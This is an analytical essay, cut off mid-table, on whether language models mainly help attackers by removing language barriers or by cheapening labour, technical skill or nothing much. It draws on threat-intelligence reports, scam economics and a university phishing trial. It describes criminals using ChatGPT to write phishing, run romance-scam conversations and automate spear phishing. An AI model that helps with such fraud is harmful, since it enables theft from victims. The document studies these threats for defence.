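# Is removing language and fluency barriers the main uplift language models give attackers?

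## What uplift is and what a language barrier consists of

Large language models are programs that can write, translate and hold a conversation in dozens of languages. Criminals and state-backed hackers use them. Much online crime depends on written messages. Phishing emails and texts trick people into clicking a link, entering a password or sending money, and in longer frauds a stranger spends weeks winning a victim's trust by chat. Clumsy wording used to be one of the better-known signs of such messages, and a language model removes it at almost no cost.

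In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast that AI would help attackers mainly in social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than machines. It noted that models could already produce lures without the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. Many security analysts go further and call this the main help that language models give attackers. Others hold that the main gain is easier targeting and conversation, or technical skill, or that little has changed because wording was never the obstacle. The disagreement depends on what counts as help and what a "language barrier" is.

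### Uplift is a difference from a baseline

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a language model than with the best tools they would otherwise have used. The baseline includes search engines, machine translation, templates, ready-made kits and hired help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift in much the same way, as the advantage a determined user gains over documents, search engines and ordinary software. It proposes an experiment that compares people using conventional tools, the model working alone, and people using the model. Dividing the third result by the first gives a ratio, U, which is 1 if the model added nothing and 5 if people did five times as well with it.

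A ratio can mislead about harm. An incompetent attacker who goes from $10 a week to $50 has a U of 5, while a gang that goes from $1 million to $1.2 million has a U of only 1.2 but takes an extra $200,000 from its victims, compared with the first attacker's extra $40. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The difference also need not be positive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

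So the fact that attackers use a model for a task does not establish that it gives them uplift. Suppose a fraudster who pasted emails into Google Translate last year pastes them into ChatGPT this year. He now uses the model for every message, but if the same number of people pay the same sums, the uplift is a few saved minutes. The same problem arises in real cases. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed insiders from scam compounds, sites often in Southeast Asia where many workers, some of them trafficked, run online frauds. All 34 insiders who spoke to them about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. This is strong evidence of use, but it doesn't show how much the compounds would have earned without ChatGPT, and they were already large and profitable businesses.

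Threat-intelligence reports, in which AI developers, security firms and agencies describe misuse they have detected, have the same gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of their operations. A developer's records can show what an attacker did with the model, but investigators have to estimate what the attacker would have done without it. Academic work has often skipped this comparison too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examined a 2023 study of AI-written phishing and found that it did not analyse how freely downloadable models would get past the defences already built into email services and operating systems. The paper adds that such a gap does not make a study wrong, but leaves the added risk unmeasured. As late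 as November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observed that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

Which baseline to choose depends on the question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most studies compare a model with web search, and that someone deciding whether to release another model might reasonably compare it with those already out. But if each release is compared only with existing models, the total uplift can grow unnoticed because each one adds little, a problem *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens to boiling a frog. For the question of what language models as a class have given attackers, the right baseline is the tools available in the years before them.

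### What attackers already had

Those tools were better than people tend to remember. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked files on computers around the world and showed its victims a ransom note. *Linguistic Analysis of WannaCry Ransomware Messages Suggests Chinese-Speaking Authors*, by the threat-intelligence firm Flashpoint, examined the notes in all 28 languages. Only three, one in English and two in Chinese, looked like they were written by a human. When the analysts ran the English note through Google Translate, the results matched the other notes by 96% or more. A ransom note is an easy case because the files are already locked and the text only has to explain how to pay. Email fraud has to persuade its victims, but machine translation worked there too. In early 2023 the email-security firm Abnormal Security described groups that ran such fraud in 13 languages with ordinary translation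 tools.

Copying took even less effort, since one competent writer can serve everyone who reuses the text. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam messages that people posted on Reddit, found near-identical wording across fake toll, postal and prize messages, and little change in their structure from one campaign to the next. But these templates made up less than 5% of the messages, and romance scams rarely resembled one another.

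A phishing kit is ready-made software, sold or rented, that supplies fake pages, templates and delivery. 16Shop, which launched in 2017, rented kits to thousands of customers until police closed it in 2023. Its tools had compromised more than 70,000 users in 43 countries, according to INTERPOL's *Notorious phishing platform shut down, arrests in international police operation* (2023). Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about online crime, reported that the service offered its fake pages in several languages and chose one based on the victim's location. Customers therefore did not need to know the victim's language or how to code. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022) describes a market in which a small group of expert authors supplies a much larger number of phishers, many of whom are not experts.

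When a crime required real conversation, attackers could hire someone to do it. Intel 471's *Outsourcing manipulation* (2021) covers business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as a manager or supplier and diverts a payment. In February 2021, a member of a Russian-language crime forum who already had access to companies' Microsoft email domains advertised for native English speakers to do the persuading. A second advert appeared on another forum in June. Two adverts are not enough to establish that there was a labour market, and Intel 471 says this kind of fraudster rarely appears on the forums, but they do show that some attackers were willing to pay for good English. The fraud was already costing US companies $1.8 billion in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

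### Five parts of the language barrier

"Language barrier" covers at least five separate difficulties: grammar and spelling, tone, cultural knowledge, live conversation, and reading victims' messages or stolen text. Before language models, machine translation had dealt with some of these but did little about the others.

Machine translation handled grammar and spelling best, and this part of the language barrier was low. By 2017, the WannaCry attackers could give Danish or Vietnamese readers a usable ransom note, apparently without knowing either language. Some errors remained, and in 2024 the NCSC still counted translation mistakes among the common signs of phishing.

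Tone is harder to get right than grammar, and a fraudster needs both, because native readers expect certain conventions as well as correct sentences. The standard example comes from JPCERT/CC's *Phishing in Japan*, written around 2010 by an Australian analyst at Japan's computer emergency response centre. Japanese companies address customers in formal, honorific language that novice learners and the translation programs of the day did not usually know. The analyst's theory was that this was one reason foreign phishers mostly left Japan alone. Translation engines then improved slowly. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes an engine with a politeness setting that produced the right level in 70 to 80% of cases in a small English-to-Korean test. If errors are independent, a five-sentence email written at that rate has at least a two-in-three chance of containing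 one. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) still called honorifics a core challenge.

An attacker also needs cultural knowledge that translation doesn't provide, such as which banks people use, how a tax office writes, and which number a customer would expect to type in. The analyst at JPCERT/CC said that the Japanese banking system was still something of a mystery even after several years in the country. Phishing kits provided some of this knowledge. 16Shop collected a web ID and card password from Japanese victims and a Social Security number from American victims, so customers who rented the kit got local knowledge with the software.

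Machine translation can translate each line of a live conversation, but it can't suggest what to write next or keep track of what the victim said earlier. Scripts help as long as the victim's replies are predictable. Gressel and colleagues found that compound workers routinely feed translated text to ChatGPT to improve its tone, and paste in the chat history to get a suggested reply. Both habits suggest that translation alone was not enough, but they don't show how much more money the workers make with ChatGPT's help.

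A language barrier also affects reading, which people forget. Reading requires a less accurate translation than writing does, because the victim never sees the result and the attacker needs only the gist. Machine translation therefore covered most reading, one document at a time. It did not pick out the valuable files from thousands of stolen ones, a task the NCSC expected AI to speed up.

### The funnel

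To compare these kinds of help, it is useful to write down how a fraud by message makes money:

net return = (messages × share delivered × share replying × share of repliers who pay × amount) − cost of sending − (number of replies × cost of following up each one)

In generic phishing, where the same message goes to many people, a click or a login replaces the reply. Each kind of help affects a different term.

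| Kind of help | Term it would change |
|---|---|
| Translation into one more language | Messages, since more people come within reach |
| Correct grammar and fitting tone | Share replying |
| Different wording in every copy | Share delivered, where filters look for repeated text |
| Facts about the individual recipient | Share replying and share who pay; adds to the cost of sending unless the research is cheap |
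| Conversation in the victim's language | Share of repliers who pay; cost of follow-up |
| Reading replies and stolen files | Amount, through a better choice of victims |
| Technical skill | Share delivered; it also opens attacks that need no message, which the formula leaves out |

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured most of a real funnel. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and redirected some of its links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. One campaign, for an online pharmacy, targeted about 347.6 million addresses. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of the messages, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy. Sending spam cost under $80 per million messages at the going price. At $80 per million, the campaign would have cost about $27,800, and each sale would have had to bring in about $990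 to cover it. A sender who controlled the network would presumably have paid less. Storm's software also varied the text of every message to get past filters, so automatic text variation was already part of the baseline by 2008.

A pharmacy site needs no conversation with its customers, so twice as many visitors of the same kind would mean twice the sales. Most frauds that rely on replies differ because someone has to answer each one. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, notes that sending an email costs almost nothing while answering a reply takes labour. If one replier in a hundred pays, each payment has to cover a hundred follow-ups. An absurd story about a West African fortune drives off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are the people worth answering. Herley argues that a more plausible email would bring more replies and even more paying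 victims, but less profit. He infers this from a model and has no scammers' accounts to test it against, but the arithmetic is sound.

In a hypothetical example, a crude scam email draws 100 replies, each reply costs $20 to follow up, and 5 people pay $1,000 each, so the scammer makes $3,000. A polished email draws 400 replies but only 6 payments, so the scammer loses $2,000. If a language model cuts the cost of follow-up to $2 per reply, the crude email makes $4,800 and the polished one $5,200. Better wording therefore raises this scammer's profit only after the cost of follow-up falls.

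### Non-native and low-skill are different things

Discussions of who benefits often conflate non-native attackers, who target people whose language they do not command well, with low-skill attackers, who have little technical or fraud experience. An attacker can be one without being the other. The NCSC's forecast groups attackers only by skill and resources, and predicts the largest gain in social engineering for the least skilled. We therefore cannot tell from it whether novices gain because they lack skill or because they write in a foreign language.

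Attackers can be native or non-native speakers of their victims' language, and skilled or unskilled, and all four combinations exist. The Russian-language forum member who had the email access and wanted English speakers was skilled and lacked only the language. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who harvested passwords from 1.8 million Android apps and ran a searchable store of stolen French data. This criminal was skilled and spoke the victims' language natively, although the model did so much of the work that it is hard to know how much of the skill was the operator's own. A phone fraud long familiar in Japan is an example of native speakers with little technical skill. The caller invents a family emergency or an unpaid bill and urges the victim to make a bank transfer, which takes nerve and a story but no hacking, and better grammar would not help.

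New recruits in scam compounds are often both low-skilled and non-native speakers of their targets' languages. Gressel and colleagues describe training that prepares people with no experience to work from playbooks. They also describe targets who write in Arabic, Spanish or Italian. When such a recruit does better with ChatGPT, the model may be supplying the language, the persuasion skills, or both, and the recruit's results alone don't show which.

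## Four answers and the reasoning behind each

People who track online crime disagree about what a language model mainly gives an attacker. Many say fluency, because the wording of a message no longer reveals that its author is foreign. Others say cheap labour, because the model can research targets and keep up conversations that used to need paid staff. Some say technical skill, because models can now write and run an attack themselves. Sceptics reply that little has changed, because wording never kept criminals from getting money. Few people hold only one of these views, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published statements that support each of the four.

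### Fluency

Clumsy wording was a warning sign that any reader could use, while most other signs take more care or knowledge to spot. Sohta (2025) gave two examples of these in *「敵」を知る* ("Knowing the Enemy"), a presentation to a Japanese ministry panel: an email that displays a real company's name but comes from another address, and a web domain in which a zero replaces the letter o. Someone who would miss both can still notice that a sentence sounds wrong, but has no easy check left if a model has corrected it.

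Yukimi Sohta works for Proofpoint, a US company that sells email security. The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025), which spells the name Sota, briefly presents the argument that unnatural wording used to make fraudulent emails easy to spot, and that generative AI has let their senders "break through the language barrier".

The argument also concerns which countries attackers choose. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, says that phishing in Japanese was long rare because hackers couldn't speak the language or judge what was culturally appropriate. His example is a supplier who has to ask a stranger at a school district to change the billing details in a contract. A Japanese reader expects such a request to take a certain form, and Kalember says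 that ChatGPT supplies it, including the parts a foreigner would not think of. Tim Manley, an analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, made a similar point in a conference session summarised in Nikkei Asia's *Google's Observations*. He said that the Japanese language had long kept international criminals out, and that AI now makes it easy to produce emails and scripts at a native speaker's level.

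Kalember's version is harder to dismiss than the one about spelling mistakes because it concerns tone and local convention. Machine translation was weak at both, though it mostly got grammar right.

Proofpoint makes the same case for other languages. The Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times (2025) reports the company's view that language and culture no longer deter cybercriminals as they once did, and that Arabic speakers should expect more personalised scams. One example is a scammer Proofpoint calls TA2900, who emails people in France and Canada in French about rent payments. This example is weaker than the Japanese one because many criminals speak French, so a scam in French does not show that anyone had to overcome a language barrier. Most of the email fraud Proofpoint tracks is still in English.

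The claim about readers and the claim about countries need different evidence. If readers relied on language errors to spot fraud, correcting a message should bring in more victims wherever the attacker sends it. If language protected whole countries, attackers should turn to places they used to ignore, which could happen without fraud rising worldwide. Suppose a gang can send ten million messages a month and moves half of them from the United States to Japan. Losses rise in Japan and fall in the United States. The gang's uplift is only the difference between what those five million messages earn in Japan and what they would have earned in the United States. A surge of phishing in Japan does not measure that difference, which could be large if American readers have grown wary and Japanese readers have not.

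This argument comes most often from companies that sell protection against phishing. In Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, Proofpoint's head for Asia-Pacific and Japan says that "there's no badly written email anymore" and reports that the company's business in the region is growing three times faster than its business worldwide. These companies gain when customers believe their staff can no longer recognise a phishing email, which is a reason for caution. But they also see more of the world's email than almost anyone else, and Proofpoint says it analyses about a quarter of it.

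A more serious difficulty is that a filter captures the message but not how its sender wrote it, let alone what the sender would have done without a model. Proofpoint's own staff also mention other causes. Sohta's slides give three reasons for attacks on Japan and list the loss of the language wall first. Another is that Japanese companies hold valuable, poorly defended secrets, and Japanese personal data sells for high prices on criminal markets. The remaining reason is that a foreign government may be behind some of the activity. Much of the phishing also came through one kit, CoGUI, which The Record links mainly to Chinese-speaking criminals.

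### Why a more convincing letter can earn less

The fluency answer relies on the assumption that a more convincing message is better for the attacker. Herley argues that Nigerian scam letters make money because they drive doubters away, which is a reason to question that assumption when a person has to answer every reply.

Herley treats the scammer as someone who must decide whom to spend effort on. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net profit from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everybody makes money only if

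*d* × *G* > (1 − *d*) × *C*, or equivalently *d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If one person in 100 would pay, pursuing everybody makes money only if the profit from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted pursuit, or $4,950 at $50 per pursuit. For a scam as notorious as the Nigerian letter, Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 would pay, or fewer, which raises the required profit to about half a million dollars. Pursuing everybody would therefore lose money, and since scammers can't tell from an email address who is gullible, they have to use the letter to find out.

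This would explain why so many of the letters mention Nigeria, even though few words are more likely to put off people who have heard of the scam. On a website that collects scam emails, Herley found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Sorting matters more as victims become rarer. In Herley's model, if the share of people who would pay falls tenfold, the number of victims a scammer can profitably find can fall a thousandfold, because the scammer also has to be much choosier.

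Herley's argument is about the far-fetched story, but readers often extend it to spelling mistakes, as if scammers made them on purpose. He rejects stupidity as an explanation partly because the scam demands mastery of a language that most Nigerians do not speak natively, so he credits the scammers with good English. A scammer with a language model could write flawless prose and keep the absurd story, which would still drive doubters away. Herley's reasoning therefore shows that the number of replies is a poor measure of fluency's value, not that fluency is worthless.

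The security blog flyingpenguin disputes his picture of the victims. It cites Ottenheimer's linguistic analysis of the letters, which says the victims have mainly been well-educated Westerners, including professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. If that is right, the letters do not simply select people who know too little to recognise a famous scam. The objection does not change the arithmetic, though, because a scammer who spends hours on people who never pay still needs a way to reduce their number, whoever the victims are.

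Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, accept Herley's explanation for scams that humans run, but argue that language models remove its premise. They write that such scams are limited by the labour of persuading people who have already replied. If a model can do the persuading, the scammer no longer needs to frighten off doubters, and a subtler approach can reach the much larger group of people who would never believe a story about a Nigerian king. Students often test whether ChatGPT's phishing emails get more clicks, but Schneier and Raghavan consider this beside the point because getting clicks was never the bottleneck.

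A variation on the earlier example of a crude and a polished email shows when one of the two arguments outweighs the other. Suppose a batch of crude emails draws 20 replies and an average of 1.5 payers, while the same number of fluent emails draws 100 replies and 2 payers. Each payer is worth $2,000, and the scammer follows up every reply.

| | Follow-up costs $50 per reply | Follow-up costs $2 per reply |
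|---|---|---|
| Crude letter | $3,000 − $1,000 = $2,000 | $3,000 − $40 = $2,960 |
| Fluent letter | $4,000 − $5,000 = −$1,000 | $4,000 − $200 = $3,800 |

If each reply costs $50 to follow up, the crude letter is much more profitable, as Herley would expect. At $2 per reply, the fluent letter is more profitable, as Schneier and Raghavan would expect. The fluent letter brings in an extra $1,000 and 80 extra replies, so the two letters are equally profitable at $12.50 per reply.

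The table also shows why there may be no single answer to how much of the gain comes from fluency. A scammer who switches from the crude letter with $50 follow-up to the fluent letter with $2 follow-up gains $1,800. If the cheaper follow-up comes first, it adds $960 and fluency then adds $840. If fluency comes first, it loses the scammer $3,000, and the cheaper follow-up then adds $4,800. A language model provides both at once, and each is worth more with the other.

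Herley's argument is weakest for generic phishing that only asks for a password, because a fake login page, like the spammers' pharmacy site, doesn't need anyone to answer its visitors. A more convincing message could pay there even without cheaper labour, if readers do respond to better wording.

### Cheap labour

Before language models, an attacker had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) describes the choice as "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". The effective kind is spear phishing, which requires a person to research each recipient and write a message to suit them. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that the need for human effort has protected ordinary people, because well-resourced attackers saved that effort for valuable targets.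 The paper expects that language models could let them tailor attacks to many people.

A made-up example shows how the protection worked and how it could fail. Suppose it costs $10 in wages to research one person and write to them, one target in 500 pays, and each payment is worth $2,000. The attacker takes in an average of $4 per target, for a net loss of $6, so nobody would run this attack on the general public, however good the messages were. If the cost per target falls to 10 cents, the attacker makes $3.90 per target with messages that are no better than before, and should go after everyone.

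Some holders of this view expect a large fall in costs. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says spear-phishing costs could fall by up to 99% at scale. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Both figures are upper estimates for big operations, which can spread the cost of building the system over many targets. A fraudster who writes to twenty companies a year would save much less.

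Language models may help attackers more by holding conversations than by doing research. Schneier and Raghavan considered frauds such as romance-baiting, where the scammer spends weeks or months on affectionate chat before steering the victim into a fake investment. They predicted that one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of these conversations at once, day and night, in any language. Models are known to sometimes state false things with complete confidence, which is a problem for most users. Schneier and Raghavan noted that this does little to hinder a scammer, who wants a partner that can improvise in response to whatever the victim brings up. Scammers who need facts about a particular target can already buy them from data brokers, who sell detailed records of people's lives.

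Language matters to the labour answer too, since someone who writes to victims all over the world needs their languages. But the labour answer also applies to a fraudster who already writes good English to English-speaking victims. That fraudster gains almost nothing from fluency, but could gain a great deal from a model that answers two hundred victims overnight.

Schneier and Raghavan were forecasting this in April 2023. Almost three years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist first talked to the targets and staff then used ChatGPT to help manipulate them. OpenAI called this mix of automated and manual work unusual among the networks it had shut down. Pasting messages into ChatGPT one at a time saves workers some minutes on each reply, but the gang still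 needs people to do it.

Human labour may also have been cheap enough already. The example's figure of $50 per follow-up fits a fraudster who values his own time. A scam compound that holds trafficked workers pays far less for their labour, and its cost per reply may have been under the $12.50 threshold before language models existed. If so, a model saves the compound little money per conversation, and any large gain would have to come from better conversations or from more of them than the compound could staff. Schneier and Raghavan wondered whether automation would lead criminals to stop imprisoning people for this work. If it did, that would be fairly good evidence that models were replacing labour.

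### Technical skill

Fluency and low-effort conversation both help an attacker persuade someone. But in many attacks, the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone, because they get in through a software flaw or with a password that someone else has already stolen. If a model can find the flaw, write the program that exploits it and carry out the steps that follow, the quality of the attacker's English hardly matters.

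There is reason to expect a large gain in technical skill, because attackers previously had fewer ways to get it. Machine translation and hired speakers already covered much of the language work, but someone who did not know how to break into a particular company's network had to study for years or hire an expensive accomplice. A phishing kit produces only the fake pages that its author built into it, and does not help the attacker work out why an attack on an unfamiliar system has failed.

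Cheaper expertise would also change which systems are worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* notes that a way into a widely used system, such as an operating system, is worth the most because it opens so many machines. Obscurity has partly protected software with few users, because an expert's time was worth more elsewhere. Ordinary people have had similar protection from spear phishing. The paper names the long tail of little-used software as one of two areas where language models could have a high impact.

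Much of the support for this answer comes from forecasts. According to Nikkei Asia, Google's forecast for 2026, which Manley presented in the session where he spoke about the Japanese language, is that attackers will use agents to automate malware production and greatly increase the speed and scale of attacks. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out steps itself. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had warned people to prepare for such attacks as a matter of routine. A few days later, OpenAI and more than 100 companies published a letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would become more advanced and harder to defend against within months, as Cirrone (2026) reported in *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*.

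OpenAI has an interest in the public believing both that its models are powerful and that criminals get little out of them. Its warnings are still worth taking seriously, because a developer can test models before outsiders see them, but they do not show who would benefit. A model that helps a professional break into ten companies in the time that one used to take gives a lot of uplift without turning any beginner into a hacker. The technical-skill answer, in its usual form, is that beginners can now do what only experts could, and that needs evidence about beginners.

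### Little has changed

A fraud involves several steps, and improving one helps only if the others can keep up. Sceptics think writing was already among the easiest steps before language models, and that the hard steps are still hard.

Getting hold of the money is one of the hard steps. Herley observes that malicious software can do many things, but few programs "output cash". Criminals steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts, they have to recruit and manage money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. In Herley's model, an attacker who has a victim's banking password but cannot make an irreversible transfer has failed and wasted the effort.

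Suppose the mules in the earlier scam-letter example can move only $3,000 from each batch of letters. At $2 per follow-up, the crude letter still makes $2,960. The fluent letter attracts $4,000 in payments, but the scammer can keep only $3,000 of that and spends $200 on replies, which leaves $2,800. Better wording therefore leaves the scammer $160 worse off. Cheaper follow-up still helps, because it cuts costs even when income is capped. Problems with cashing out therefore weaken the fluency answer more than the labour answer.

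Reaching victims is another hard step. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI judged that how a scam distributes its messages matters significantly to its success, regardless of how much the scammers use AI. In the Cambodian romance scam, targeted social media advertisements appear to have attracted many of the victims. The same report describes propaganda operations in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, apparently because more popular accounts had posted the successful ones. OpenAI warns that its evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between scams, but posts from one batch make a fairly good natural comparison because the same people wrote them with the same tool.

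*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, gives the sceptics a general method for assessing marginal risk, which is essentially uplift measured as added risk to society. An analyst must first identify the attackers and their method, estimate how much harm they already cause, and describe existing defences. The analyst can then ask what the model adds, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

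Applying the method to phishing exposes assumptions that people tend to leave unstated. The conclusion that fluent text makes phishing much more harmful assumes that good text used to be scarce and that existing defences will not stop the extra messages. Kapoor and colleagues note that, besides its gap on defences, the 2023 phishing study did not examine whether writing was already cheap without AI. Many filters do not depend on clumsy prose, and the researchers expect the defences built into email services and operating systems to work on messages from both humans and models. They add that distributing disinformation, which involves maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators, probably costs far more than writing it.

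The paper examined studies of seven kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete, so it leaves open how large the added risk is in general. Its scope is also narrower than the question here because it covers only models that anyone can download, although it counts older technologies among the possible baselines. For one technical use, the automated discovery of software flaws, it judged the added risk to be low. That judgement dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. People who hold the technical-skill answer think this assumption has failed or soon will.

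Sceptics most readily cite OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). By then the company had shut down and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including hackers, scammers, and propaganda and surveillance operations. In the hacking cases, it found no evidence of new tactics or that its models had provided "novel offensive capabilities". TurnTo23's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, a news report on the publication, quotes Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat-intelligence engineering, as seeing "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, spoke of "new tools to do the same old job", but added that in AI even evolution moves fast.

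This is good evidence against the claim that criminals in 2025 were using ChatGPT to do things nobody could do before. It is much weaker evidence about uplift. Sending a scam text, translating it and chatting with a victim are all old capabilities, but a gang that could do them at a hundredth of the cost would gain enormously. The labour answer is a claim about efficiency, so a finding of efficiency gains cannot refute it. The size of those gains is what matters, and OpenAI did not measure it. The company also sees only what people do on its own service and says it cannot verify what they do elsewhere.

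The same report contains one of the clearest statements in favour of fluency. Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to help write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and often asked it to adjust the tone or use local terms. OpenAI concluded that the advantage they sought came from "linguistic fluency, localization, and persistence", which it said probably meant fewer language errors, faster coding and faster adjustments when something failed. But the hackers left implausible contact details in their signatures, which a careful reader could have noticed however good the prose was. OpenAI could see what the hackers wanted from the model, but not whether it brought them more victims.

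### Where the answers part

All four sides can agree that attackers use language models heavily and that translation is among the most common uses, but they disagree about which step used to hold attackers back.

| Answer | What held attackers back | Who gains most | What we should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Readers noticed foreign wording, and attackers avoided languages they could not write | Non-native attackers | Better wording alone brings more victims; fraud grows fastest where language used to protect people |
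| Cheap labour | Research and conversation took paid time | Anyone whose fraud needs individual attention | Personal messages beat generic ones that are just as fluent; each worker handles more victims |
| Technical skill | Few people could break into systems | Low-skill attackers | Beginners carry out attacks that used to need experts, including attacks with no message |
| Little has changed | Delivering messages and moving money | Nobody gains much | Losses follow older trends and respond to filters and payment controls more than to new models |

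Some observations would fit several answers. A rise in fraud against Japanese victims could come from fluency, cheaper conversation in Japanese or a better phishing kit. A scam worker who asks ChatGPT to translate a reply gets both a translation and cheap labor. Counting such requests cannot separate these two benefits or show whether the most common use is also the most profitable.

Other comparisons do distinguish between these answers. If the main gain is cheaper labour, English-speaking fraudsters who target English speakers should benefit almost as much as foreigners do. If it is fluency, they should hardly benefit at all. An experiment can also compare a clumsy message with a correct one that has the same content, and then a correct generic message with an equally correct personal one. The first gap should be larger if fluency is the main gain, and the second if labour is. The technical-skill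 answer implies nothing about either comparison. Testing it requires finding out what beginners can do with a model that they could not do with a search engine and a rented kit.

The sceptics can accept that a well-written email gets more clicks and still expect victims' losses to stay about the same, because filters stop the additional messages, banks block the transfers, or the gang lacks the mules to move more money. A higher click rate would therefore support the fluency answer without refuting the sceptics. Evidence against them would have to show that criminals received more money in places or kinds of fraud where models had removed an obstacle and nothing else had changed.

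## Does fluent wording by itself make more people fall for a message?

Employers often test their staff by sending them harmless imitation phishing emails and counting how many people click the link. Researchers have used the same method to compare human-written messages with model-written ones. A click does not by itself earn a criminal any money, but click rates are better evidence than opinions about which emails look convincing, because they show what people do in their own inboxes while busy and distracted.

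Hardly any studies have compared a clumsily worded message with a correctly worded one that says the same thing. Researchers have instead tested, on tens of thousands of people, whether a model's correct prose works better than a competent person's, and whether adding facts about the recipient makes a well-written message more effective.

### The trial at TU Braunschweig

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The researchers searched the web for every employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 employees. They then sent four kinds of message.

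The human-written generic email followed a template from earlier security training and asked staff to change their password for the university's file-sharing service. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other generic email, which invited staff to take a survey. For the spear phishing, smaller models running on the researchers' own hardware used the public information to write an individual email to each recipient. A senior researcher experienced in phishing also wrote emails to 100 people by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

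| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Spear phishing, model-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives a 10.0% click rate for model-written spear phishing because it divides the clicks by all 3,310 emails sent. The table divides by delivered emails throughout.

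The two generic emails come closest to a test of wording, and the model's email did slightly worse. The difference and its uncertainty are easy to work out:

difference = 65/1,735 − 79/1,918 = 3.75% − 4.12% ≈ −0.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.0375 × 0.9625 / 1,735 + 0.0412 × 0.9588 / 1,918) ≈ 0.64 points

95% interval ≈ −0.37 ± 1.96 × 0.64 ≈ −1.6 to +0.9 points

So the model's email might have drawn up to 1.6 fewer clicks per 100 recipients, or up to 0.9 more. On a rate of 4.1%, a gain of 0.9 would be about a fifth more clicks, which would be useful to a criminal who sends millions of messages. But the trial makes a doubling very unlikely for these two emails.

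However, the emails differed in more than their author. One was about a password, while the other was a survey invitation in both English and the local language. Staff may also have recognised the password email because it closely resembled those they had seen in training. Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of wording or created the appearance of one. The interval also accounts only for chance in who received which email, not for the use of a single text from each author. A different survey invitation from the same model might have done much better or worse.

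Two features of the set-up affect all the rates. The university exempted the emails from its spam filter, so the results measure only how readers responded. It also told staff a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming. Czybik and colleagues think this lowered the click rates, and cite *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (2019), a field experiment at a government ministry in which people who had not been warned clicked more often.

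### Personal detail helps, but does not triple the clicks

Model-written spear phishing probably does get more clicks than generic phishing, which suggests that facts about the recipient matter more than good prose. The widely noticed finding that it "almost triples the click rate compared to generic phishing" probably gets the size of the effect wrong, because it compares two different groups of people.

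The researchers could send spear phishing only to people with public information online. Of the 3,653 generic emails that arrived, 3,106 went to people the web search had found nothing about. These people clicked less often whatever email they received. Some of them may hardly use their work email. Mail servers accepted only 83% of the messages to this group, compared with 91% of the generic messages to people with public information, which suggests that more of this group's addresses were dead or neglected.

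The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. The results, in an appendix to the paper, allow a fairer comparison.

| Public information | Generic, human-written | Generic, model-written | Spear phishing, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
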